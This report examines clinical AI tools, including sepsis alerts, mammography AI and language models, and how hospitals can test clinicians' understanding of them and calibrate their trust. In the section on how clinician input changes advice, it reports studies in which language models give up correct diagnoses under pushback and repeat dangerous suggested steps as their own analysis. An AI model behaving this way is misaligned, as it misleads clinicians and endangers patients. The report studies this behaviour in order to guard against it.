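# Testing clinicians' understanding of AI tools and measuring their trust by risk and benefit before clinical use

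## Clinical AI tools and the decision to start using them

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a trained model to predict, detect, recommend or draft something that clinicians use in a patient's care. Hospitals have for decades run statistical models that score a patient's risk of getting worse, while other tools, such as the language models that write up a consultation, are recent. All of them make mistakes, and the doctor or nurse who reads the output is usually the one who can catch them. Before introducing a tool, a hospital can therefore check whether those clinicians know what the tool can and cannot do, and whether its likely benefits and harms justify the trust they place in it.

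### A sepsis alert, an image reader and a language model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. Probably the most widespread warning software in the US comes from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records (the systems that hold patients' charts, orders and test results). Epic's model combines vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, drugs and nursing assessments into a score from 0 to 100 for each patient and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score crosses a cut-off. By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals had the second version of the model in August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

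Image-reading AI tools look for disease in scans. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial enrolled 105,934 women, and for about half of them a commercial AI product scored the mammogram from 1 to 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (Lund University). Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. The trial's main publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), had a non-inferiority design, meant to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. The 12% is therefore weaker evidence of an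 improvement than it looks. The ASCO Post also reports 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, with no rise in false positives. These results come from the software, the radiologists and the reading rule together, so a clinic using the same software with another rule could not count on them.

Language models, which generate text, do two different jobs in clinics. The first is to turn the conversation between doctor and patient into a draft for the chart. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a review of the evidence for a meeting of physicians, reports that pilot projects saved 31 to 47% of documentation time, and lists factual errors in the record among the drawbacks. The second job is to propose diagnoses, tests and treatment plans. When a system does this in sequence, a mistake in an early step can lead to a plan that reads well but is wrong. The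 same review also cites urgent-care settings where AI assistance reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%.

Checking a drafted note is a different task from checking an alert. A sepsis alert contains one statement about one patient, which the doctor can check at the bedside, but a drafted note contains dozens, and the doctor has to remember the visit well enough to spot a false one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, so clinicians who leave the note to software may remember the patient less well.

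### How widely clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed US physicians in January and February. Among respondents, 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who only know that their practice has such tools.) Most use was for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. For help with diagnosis, the figure was 17%, up from 12% two years earlier.

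Figures for institutions are patchier. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their health record in 2024, including 86% of those in a multi-hospital system and 37% of independent ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI, the kind that produces text, in their health records that year, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* described a market-research survey of executives at 120 health systems, in which 75% had at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025. That 59% is lower than the 71% of hospitals a year before, but the surveys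 put different questions to different people, so only the direction of change is safe to take from them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Makers and researchers describe an alert's accuracy with a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is what a nurse looking at an alarm needs to know.

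Take a sepsis alert with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 admissions, of whom 20 have sepsis. The alert flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Of the 980 patients without sepsis it wrongly flags 10%, which is 98 people. That makes 116 alarms, 18 of them right, so the positive predictive value is 18 ÷ 116, or about 16%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

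Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, largely determines what share of an alert's alarms are correct. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same alert raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are correct. A clinician who hears "90% accurate" and expects nine in ten alarms to be correct will be badly wrong in both settings. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The alert classifies 900 of the first 1,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly because only 20 have sepsis.

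Real alerts behave much like the example. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients in 198,494 hospital visits, and no clinician saw the scores. Wong and colleagues studied the same model at four other health systems just after it went live, and set each system's cut-off so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases.

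| Setting | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2.0% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 82% | 81% | 11% |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 60% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 60% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 96% | 20% |

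Michigan and Emory had similar rates of sepsis, but an alert at Emory was about twice as likely to be correct because the model wrongly flagged far fewer patients there. The cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could get an alert that performs very differently.

The table omits some information a user would want. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before a reliable score was possible. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they had been included, the alert would have caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. The table also counts each patient once, although the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that staff would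 have to deal with between 21 and 35 high scores to find one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. The 11% at Mass General Brigham is based on the definition researchers mostly use, and the figure was 6.8% under the one used for US hospital quality reporting.

Dutta and colleagues tested whether a sepsis alert adds anything to what the clinician already suspects. They used the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Excluding scores that came after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not change the AUROC. Excluding scores that came after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they are worried about sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

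### Who decides, and what each of them can know

The maker of an AI tool knows how it built the model, what data went into it and how the model performed in the company's own tests, but those results may not hold elsewhere. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the outside studies and found 0.65. For the second version, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 and Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's figures held up reasonably well. A buyer who had only Epic's figures could not have known which version would perform as reported.

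In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority only over AI tools that meet the legal definition of a medical device. Congress has excluded several kinds of software, including some programs that advise clinicians who can independently review the basis for the advice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, and MedTech Dive counts a record 331 in 2025. The FDA authorised most of these devices through a route called 510(k), in which it decides whether a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

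Hospitals have largely used sepsis alerts without FDA clearance. A company press release, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, dates the first clearance of a continuous sepsis monitor to May 2026. If the company is right, hundreds of hospitals had already been using Epic's alert without clearance. Regulation of generative AI is even less settled. The Congressional Research Service found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. In August, the FDA (2026) was asking the public how to assess the risks of these devices and monitor them after sale.

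A hospital can find out how a tool performs on its own patients, which neither the maker nor the regulator knows. The silent run at Mass General Brigham is a good model. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 71% and 57% had done so for all or most of their models. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, in a survey with a response rate of about half, and 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy. Three-quarters named more than one accountable body, most often a special AI committee (66%) or department heads (60%). Because clinicians don't see the tool's output during a silent run, it cannot show what they will do with that output.

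The individual clinician is the last to decide whether to use a tool, and knows the patient best but may know very little about the tool. AHRQ advises clinicians to ask how accurate it is, which patients the maker tested it on, which groups it works less well for and how it affects outcomes, but acknowledges that in practice they may get a new tool with minimal explanation or training. In the American Medical Association survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training, and 11% of those who had received some had received a lot. The Digital Medicine Society describes doctors who use consumer chatbots for notes and for looking things up, often without any hospital oversight, which leaves the decision to the doctor alone.

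People disagree about who should be responsible for clinical AI tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. They argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is hard to deny for a model's design and its known ways of failing. It is less convincing for performance at a given hospital, because no one could have seen the differences between Michigan and Emory without data from both. For now, legal and professional standards leave responsibility for the decision with the physician.

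### Why approval does not settle the matter

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the tool when being wrong would do harm. Reliance is whether the person follows, changes or rejects the tool's advice. Trustworthiness is how far the tool deserves trust for a given task, whatever its users feel. The three can easily differ. A doctor may say they distrust the sepsis alert and still order antibiotics every time it fires, which is why researchers measure trust both by questionnaire and by behaviour.

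Approval is evidence of only part of a tool's trustworthiness. The FDA judges a device under defined conditions, usually before wide use, and performance can shift when hospitals use it with other patients and in other routines. The FDA also does not review the clinicians who will use the tool at a particular hospital, whose results with the same approved tool can differ. The Digital Medicine Society cites studies in which AI assistance made some clinicians more accurate and others less accurate, with no reliable way to predict who would benefit.

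AHRQ calls the clinician the "final filter" for all these tools and doubts that the filter works consistently. People watch an automated system less closely when it is nearly always right, so they miss its rare errors. They also show automation bias, a tendency to favour the machine's suggestion over other evidence, including their own judgement. Time pressure and heavy workloads make this bias worse, and both tend to be present from the start because hospitals often buy these tools to relieve busy staff.

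Clinicians can just as easily trust a sepsis alert too little. In the worked example, 98 of 116 alarms are false, and if alarms are independent, a nurse has about a 43% chance of seeing five false ones in a row. Unless someone has told her to expect this, she may reasonably conclude that the alert is broken and ignore the sixth. AHRQ describes the aim as a calibrated level of trust, with enough confidence to use a tool's strengths and enough caution to catch its failures. For this nurse, that would mean examining every patient the alert flags, knowing that about five in six will not have sepsis.

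## What it means to understand a tool's capabilities and limits

Understanding a tool takes several kinds of knowledge, and a person can easily have some of them without the others. For example, a nurse may know that about five in six alarms from her ward's sepsis alert are false. A general course on AI would not have taught her that, and she could know it without knowing which alarms to doubt or what to do about them.

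### Four kinds of knowledge

AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI works and goes wrong. Product knowledge is knowing what the maker states about a particular tool, such as its purpose, its accuracy and the patients it is meant for. Case recognition is recognising when the tool handles the present patient or question badly, and fallback knowledge is knowing what to do in that case. NHS England's *Developing healthcare workers’ confidence in artificial intelligence (AI) (Part 2)* also separates AI literacy from product knowledge, with foundational education for all staff and product-specific training for users.

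For Epic's sepsis alert and its need for an early blood count, the four kinds might look like this:

| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | A model can give a poor prediction when data are missing |
| Product knowledge | This alert needs a blood count in the first hour |
| Case recognition | This patient arrived 40 minutes ago and has no blood count |
| Fallback knowledge | Ignore the score, examine the patient for sepsis and look again when the blood count is back |

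AI literacy alone is not enough to understand stroke software. Some products check brain scans for a blocked large artery and move suspicious scans up the queue so a specialist reads them sooner. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, warned that users may not know the software is intended only for this purpose. It cannot rule out a blockage, and some products do not cover every artery in the brain. A doctor who understands machine learning well could still read "no flag" as "no blockage", because no general course covers which arteries a particular company tested. The FDA based its warning on information from real-world use but did not estimate how many users were mistaken.

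*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar misuse of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer coming back after curative treatment. People used it to choose the initial treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations.

A doctor can also have the product knowledge but be unable to apply it. For example, a doctor might correctly quote the sepsis alert's sensitivity and specificity but not know the chance that an alarm is true, because calculating it also requires the rate of sepsis on the ward. Other limits only have to be noticed, but a doctor who knows about the blood count may still miss, on a busy night, that this patient doesn't have one.

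Recognising a case the tool handles badly is of little use to a clinician who has no other way to do the task. One German medical student interviewed for *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding* (Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues, 2024) wanted to know how to turn off a tool's features and what "my fallback level" was. If a tool drafts notes, the doctor can easily write them instead. The fallback is harder on a ward where a risk score has replaced an older checklist that newer staff never learned.

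People do not have to acquire the four in this order. A radiographer who has used a tool for two years may know which scans it misreads without having read the manual. But learning this way takes many cases and feedback on them, which nobody has on the first day of use.

### What clinicians say they need to know

Mingels and colleagues asked eight Dutch clinicians what they would want to know about an AI decision-support tool, and eight AI experts what clinicians ought to know. The interviews took place between August and November 2024 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. At the end, each participant read and commented on descriptions of the same model in three existing formats. The researchers sorted the answers into four themes: the target population, clinically meaningful outcomes, warnings and limits, and accessible design.

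Clinicians wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the makers had left out. One wondered whether a model built on patients with one degree of lymph-node spread would suit a patient with more spread. Clinicians need this information for case recognition, and their interest in it is probably the most useful finding in the study.

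Clinicians found the AUROC too abstract. One pointed out that a model can have an AUROC of 0.88 and still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand. They preferred results reported as false positives and false negatives, and wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on. Another clinician could work out what the measures meant each time, but not whether a given value was good.

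Warnings caused the most disagreement. The experts thought that makers often write the limitations section too vaguely, and that developers without clinical training cannot write it well alone. Some wanted the software to refuse patients outside its scope. Clinicians were divided on this, and one objected that some 72-year-olds are in better shape than people in their 60s, so the judgement should stay with the doctor. That is a good reason not to withhold treatment because of age, but a weaker one for trusting the model's prediction, because a model with no data on people over 70 is untested on fit 72-year-olds too.

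Participants wanted a short summary inside the software they already use, with more detail on request. Several doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read more. None of the four themes covers what a clinician should do after deciding that the tool does not suit the patient.

Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than most. All eight worked in specialist or academic hospitals. Mingels and colleagues also note that many seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which may have limited their ability to say what they needed. The themes are a sensible list of topics for a briefing, but they are weak evidence of how common each wish is.

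### Model cards and labels

One of the three formats was the model card, a short structured description of a model. According to *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, the original version has nine sections, including intended use, training data, performance measures and caveats. Its designers intended it for developers. The second format, Model Facts, adapts the model card for clinicians and borrows from the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks to patients. The third was TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for researchers who publish prediction models.

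Participants liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least. But Model Facts left out two things clinicians had just said they needed, the number of patients in the training data and the exclusion criteria. TRIPOD-AI included both. The ranking is not very reliable because everyone saw the formats in the same order, but brevity does conflict with completeness. *AID-RT* presents a model card for radiotherapy and notes that a completed card can easily exceed ten pages.

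A card is most useful when it states limits that a clinician can check against a patient. *SMART*, another proposed format, includes a sample card for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The card specifies that the model is for adults aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis, in a hospital outpatient clinic, so a doctor can check in seconds whether a patient fits. The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) cites "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting" as an example of too broad a description. It also advises physicians to ask more questions when a card lists no exclusions or known ways of failing, calls a tool "validated" without saying how, or reports no bias without showing results for subgroups.

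Even a good model card helps only those who read and understand it. Mingels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people did not understand the performance table in Model Facts. Cards are still uncommon, according to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study. In the US, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes to drop the model card requirement for certified health record software. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency says the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful. That criticism is partly fair, since the Dutch interviews show which page clinicians like but not whether it helps them recognise a bad case. If the requirement is dropped, though, hospitals will have to ask each maker for the same facts.

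### Why limits are harder to state for language models

A sepsis alert does one thing, so its maker can in principle list the patients it fails on, while a language model accepts anything a doctor types. In 2024, FDA scientist Aldo Badano told an advisory committee that open-ended inputs and outputs make it difficult even to define a generative device's intended use, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

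A tool's accuracy on one task may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on a similar one. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models the same 1,035 diagnostic cases with and without multiple-choice options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Clinical diagnosis has no list of answer options, so a multiple-choice score overstates how well a model will diagnose real patients. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones would probably do better in both formats. But even GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the seven, fell from 100% to 84.8% on one set of skin cases when the options were removed.

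An AI tool can also give different answers to the same question. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed each patient's medication ten times using identical inputs. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) got highly consistent results. This variation can be hard to see in an average score. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on the same clinical questions. The overall score moved by at most one point, but roughly 8 to 20% of individual questions, depending on the test, scored differently between runs.

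The variation matters more when the model places orders itself. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small open models work in a simulated health record and repeat each task five times. At the more random of two settings, the larger model ordered something in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. The benchmark failed 22 of the 43 in every run, so its scores for those tasks did not show that the orders differed. These models failed most of the tasks, and better ones may well be more consistent, but a pass-or-fail score could also hide variation in their orders.

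A model's answers can also depend on the product through which it is used. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through both ChatGPT and the programming interface that researchers usually test. Answers from ChatGPT and the programming interface differed clearly in length, formatting and readability. Their medical content differed only slightly more than it did between repeated runs of the same product, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on published tests.

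*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' ratings varied less than physicians' ratings in every scenario, so variation alone is no reason to reject a model. But because a model's answers can vary, its maker can often state a limit only as a failure rate over many runs, and a clinician who sees one answer cannot tell whether it is typical.

### How the clinician's input changes the advice

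Doctors often have a diagnosis in mind when they consult a language model, and mentioning it changes the answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured by how much. They took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and removed the doctors' reasoning. They then gave each case to 21 configurations of eight models, 20 times under each of three conditions:

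- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert's notes, with a list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one and sensible next steps.
- The model saw misleading notes, in which the correct diagnosis was missing and the next steps were mistakes an inexperienced doctor might make.

Whenever there were notes, the instructions told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

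With the expert's notes, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. With the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The gain from expert notes is less impressive because a model could get credit by copying the right answer from the list, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate copying from better reasoning.

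The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the mistaken next steps that clinicians rated as potentially fatal, the models on average repeated 32.1% in at least one of the 20 runs and 5.3% in more than half of the runs. The responses presented these steps as the model's own analysis, so a doctor could easily think the model had independently reached the same conclusion when it was repeating the doctor's mistake.

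Arguing with a model does not reliably show who is right. When GPT-4o had the wrong diagnosis and the clinician argued for the correct one, it always accepted the correction, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on accepted only about 27% of the correct arguments and 6 to 7% of the wrong ones.

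A doctor's opinion seems to influence AI models more than a lay person's. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the same wrong diagnosis in the same words and changed only the source. Its final accuracy was 64.9% when the opinion came from experienced clinicians and 71.8% when it came from lay people. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models also changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations after the patient voiced a belief or simply disagreed.

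For models that are easily swayed by a clinician's opinion, Lopez and colleagues advise asking for the model's view before sharing one's own. They also tested adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. With GPT-5, this recovered the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading notes but did not reliably stop the model from repeating the most dangerous steps. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The study also did not measure what doctors would have done with the advice. Even so, anyone who trains clinicians to use a language model should find out how that model responds to a wrong suggestion.

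### Whether clinicians need to know how a model works

People disagree about whether clinicians must understand how a model reaches its output or only how well it performs. Much of the argument is about explainability, which means giving users some insight into why a model made a prediction. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, the standard example is a heat map that colours the parts of a scan by their importance to the AI's result.

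Funer and colleagues interviewed 15 medical students in 2021 about two hypothetical tools, one for guiding surgery and one for planning the treatment of kidney disease. All the students wanted proof of benefit first. Some would then rely on the tool, while others thought a doctor must be able to check each recommendation.

The best argument for relying on performance is statistical. If a tool is right more often than the doctor, a doctor who overrules it whenever its reasoning looks odd will catch some errors but also reject good advice, and may well make more mistakes overall. One student would accept the AI's occasional errors in return for avoiding more of their own. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* adds that clinicians already use paracetamol and MRI without fully understanding how they work. It also reports that clinicians seem worse at catching a model's major errors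 when the model comes with explanations. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about reading electrocardiograms, most of the clinicians did not mind how an algorithm reached its decision as long as its accuracy was high.

One argument for understanding how a tool works is that a trial result is an average, and the doctor has to decide whether a particular patient is an exception. One student imagined a surgical assistant that first marked the structures it had recognised and then showed where to cut. A surgeon who saw that it had misidentified a structure would reject the cut, and an accuracy figure could not have revealed that error. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, found that people consider explanations crucial when the AI disagrees with the clinician.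 The comparison with MRI is weak here because a scanner does not recommend an operation.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether a hospital should use a tool at all depends mainly on measured performance. Kelly (2026) argues this in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, and asks makers to show that predicted probabilities match what happens, that performance holds up in each group of patients, and that the model's reported uncertainty rises on unfamiliar cases. With that information, a clinician could recognise many bad cases without knowing how the model works. The surgeon in the student's example needs to see what the tool recognised, but doesn't need to know how a neural network recognises it. So for alerts and image readers, detailed performance figures and some knowledge of what the tool has picked up are probably enough.

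Language models are a problem for both views. Their performance depends partly on what the clinician types, so no single accuracy figure describes it. Their explanations are also an unreliable check, because in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues the models did not indicate which of their suggestions had come from the clinician.

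## How to test that understanding

A hospital can find out whether clinicians understand a tool by asking them, testing them or watching them use it. Watching them takes the most resources but gives the strongest evidence. The table lists five formats, from weakest evidence to strongest, with an invented example of each for the sepsis alert that needs a blood count in the first hour.

| Format | Example | What the score counts |
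|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I know when this alert's score is unreliable," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Average agreement |
| Written knowledge test | "On this ward, 16% of alarms are correct. Of 50 patients the alert flags, about how many have sepsis?" | Correct answers (here, 8) |
| Knowledge task | With the screen and instructions at hand: "What does the alert need before you can use its score in the first hour?" | Users who answer correctly, item by item |
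| Failure-prediction test | "This patient arrived 40 minutes ago. Here is the chart. Will the alert be right about this patient?" | Correct predictions, counted separately for the tool's successes and failures |
| Seeded-error test | In a simulated shift, the alert shows a low score for a patient with clear signs of sepsis | Errors the clinician catches, and correct advice the clinician rejects |

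Weaker formats, such as written questions, are still useful for explaining mistakes in the simulation. If a nurse misses the low score, a written question can show whether the nurse didn't know about the blood count or knew but was too busy to check.

### Self-rating

Most research on what doctors know about AI relies on doctors' ratings of their own knowledge. Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues (2025), in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees, 76 of which assessed knowledge of AI. Participants rated themselves in 66 of these, and only 10 used an objective test, which counted correct responses to statements about what AI is and how people use it.

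Hwang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of physicians and trainees have high AI knowledge and 36% have low knowledge. Those figures combine many self-ratings with a few test results, and the studies differed so much that the averages are not very informative. Only 14 of the 115 surveys covered attitudes to a specific application, while the other 101 covered attitudes to AI in health care generally.

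Researchers often use a published questionnaire. *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers*, a review of 12 studies by Iyamu, Wheelans and colleagues (2026), describes three:

- The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS) has 12 items, three each on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics.
- The Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (MAILS) has 34 items and also covers confidence in one's own ability to deal with AI.
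- The Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

Respondents typically rate how much they agree with each statement, and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings. All three scales measure AI literacy rather than knowledge of a particular product, and none was written for health care.

A high self-rating shows only that someone feels competent, and that feeling can grow much faster than knowledge. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 139 students in Taiwan a three-hour workshop on using and checking ChatGPT. The students rated their AI literacy just before and just after the workshop. Their ratings rose in all four areas of the questionnaire by 0.69 to 0.93 standard deviations, a medium to large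 change.

The study by Liu and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test students' knowledge. Students who have just spent three hours on a subject will probably feel better at it whether or not they learned much. The four areas of AI literacy also overlapped heavily, with correlations of up to 0.93, so a student who felt good at applying AI usually felt good at evaluating it too. Liu and colleagues call the outcome "self-perceived" AI literacy and recommend performance-based assessment in future studies.

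The obvious check would be to have the same clinicians rate their knowledge of a tool and then take a test on it, but studies that do this are hard to find. A 2021 German study, described by Iyamu and colleagues, came close. Medical students answered nine multiple-choice questions about algorithms in clinical cases and marked each answer "I do not know", "I suppose" or "I'm sure". A hospital could copy this at almost no cost. Wrong answers marked "I'm sure" are the most worrying, because a clinician who is sure has no reason to look anything up.

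### Written knowledge tests

A written test has right answers, so confidence alone won't produce a good score. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a bank of at least 50 questions, mostly single-choice, covering AI basics, risks, ethics and law. Such a bank would mostly test AI literacy. The hard part is writing questions about the tool itself, which the hospital has to do using the maker's documents and its own silent run.

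In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options matter as much as the right one, because clinicians can rule out silly options without understanding the tool. For example, a question about what an unflagged scan means in stroke software should include the wrong option "no large artery is blocked", because the FDA has warned about that misinterpretation.

The simplest scoring rule is the share of correct answers. Suppose a doctor gets 18 of 20 right, which is 90%. If the 20 questions are a sample from a much larger set that the hospital could have asked, another 20 might have gone differently. A standard way to put a range on the doctor's true level is the Wilson interval:

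limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct (0.9), n is the number of questions (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre comes out at 0.836 and the margin at 0.137, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The doctor may know nearly everything or miss almost a third of it. More questions narrow the range, but slowly:

| Questions | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
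|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

This makes a pass mark of 18 out of 20 less strict and less fair than it sounds. A doctor who would get 80% of the full set right has about a 21% chance of passing on one attempt, and about a 50% chance of passing within three attempts if each uses fresh questions. A doctor who would get 90% of the full set right fails a single attempt about 32% of the time.

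Guessing raises scores further. With four options per question, someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will average 70%.

A test has no sampling error if it covers everything that matters. If a tool has only six facts that a user must know, a hospital can ask about all six. It would then make sense to require six correct answers rather than set a pass mark, because a total score counts every mistake equally. A doctor who scores 18 out of 20 on a longer test may have missed two details about the training data, or may wrongly believe that an unflagged scan is normal.

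Passing the test shows that a clinician knew the facts when asked, but not that they would notice a missing blood count on the ward.

### Knowledge tasks in medical-device testing

Medical device makers have a more systematic way to decide which mistakes matter. It comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people use equipment and how its design can cause errors. The FDA set out its version in general guidance in 2016.

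The maker first describes the users, where they will work and the user interface. The FDA counts labels, instructions and training materials as part of the interface, along with the screen. The maker then breaks the use of the device into tasks. For a blood glucose meter, the FDA lists seven, starting with inserting the test strip and ending with reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do. AI tools require little physical handling, so most of their risk is in those last steps.

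For each task, the maker works out what a user could do wrong and what harm could follow. A critical task is one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. The results go into a table, the use-related risk analysis. Two members of the agency's human factors team, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, present the recommended columns. An invented entry for stroke software might look like this:

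| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Interpret a scan that the software has not flagged |
| Possible use error | The doctor concludes that no large artery is blocked |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with a blockage waits in the ordinary queue |
| Potential harm | Permanent brain damage |
| Severity | Serious |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | A note beside each unflagged scan that it may still show a blockage |
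| Validation method | Knowledge task: "This scan has no flag. What can you conclude?" |

The last entry is a knowledge task, a question that checks understanding the tester can't observe, such as what a doctor concludes when a scan has no flag.

The maker then runs a validation test on the final design, usually in simulated use. Research Collective's *Introduction*, a consultancy's guide to the FDA's 2016 guidance, says the test should cover every critical task and include at least 15 people from each user group. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, reports that the FDA updated this guidance in 2026 but still expects representative users from each distinct group. If both radiologists and emergency doctors will use the stroke software, the maker would therefore need at least 30 participants.

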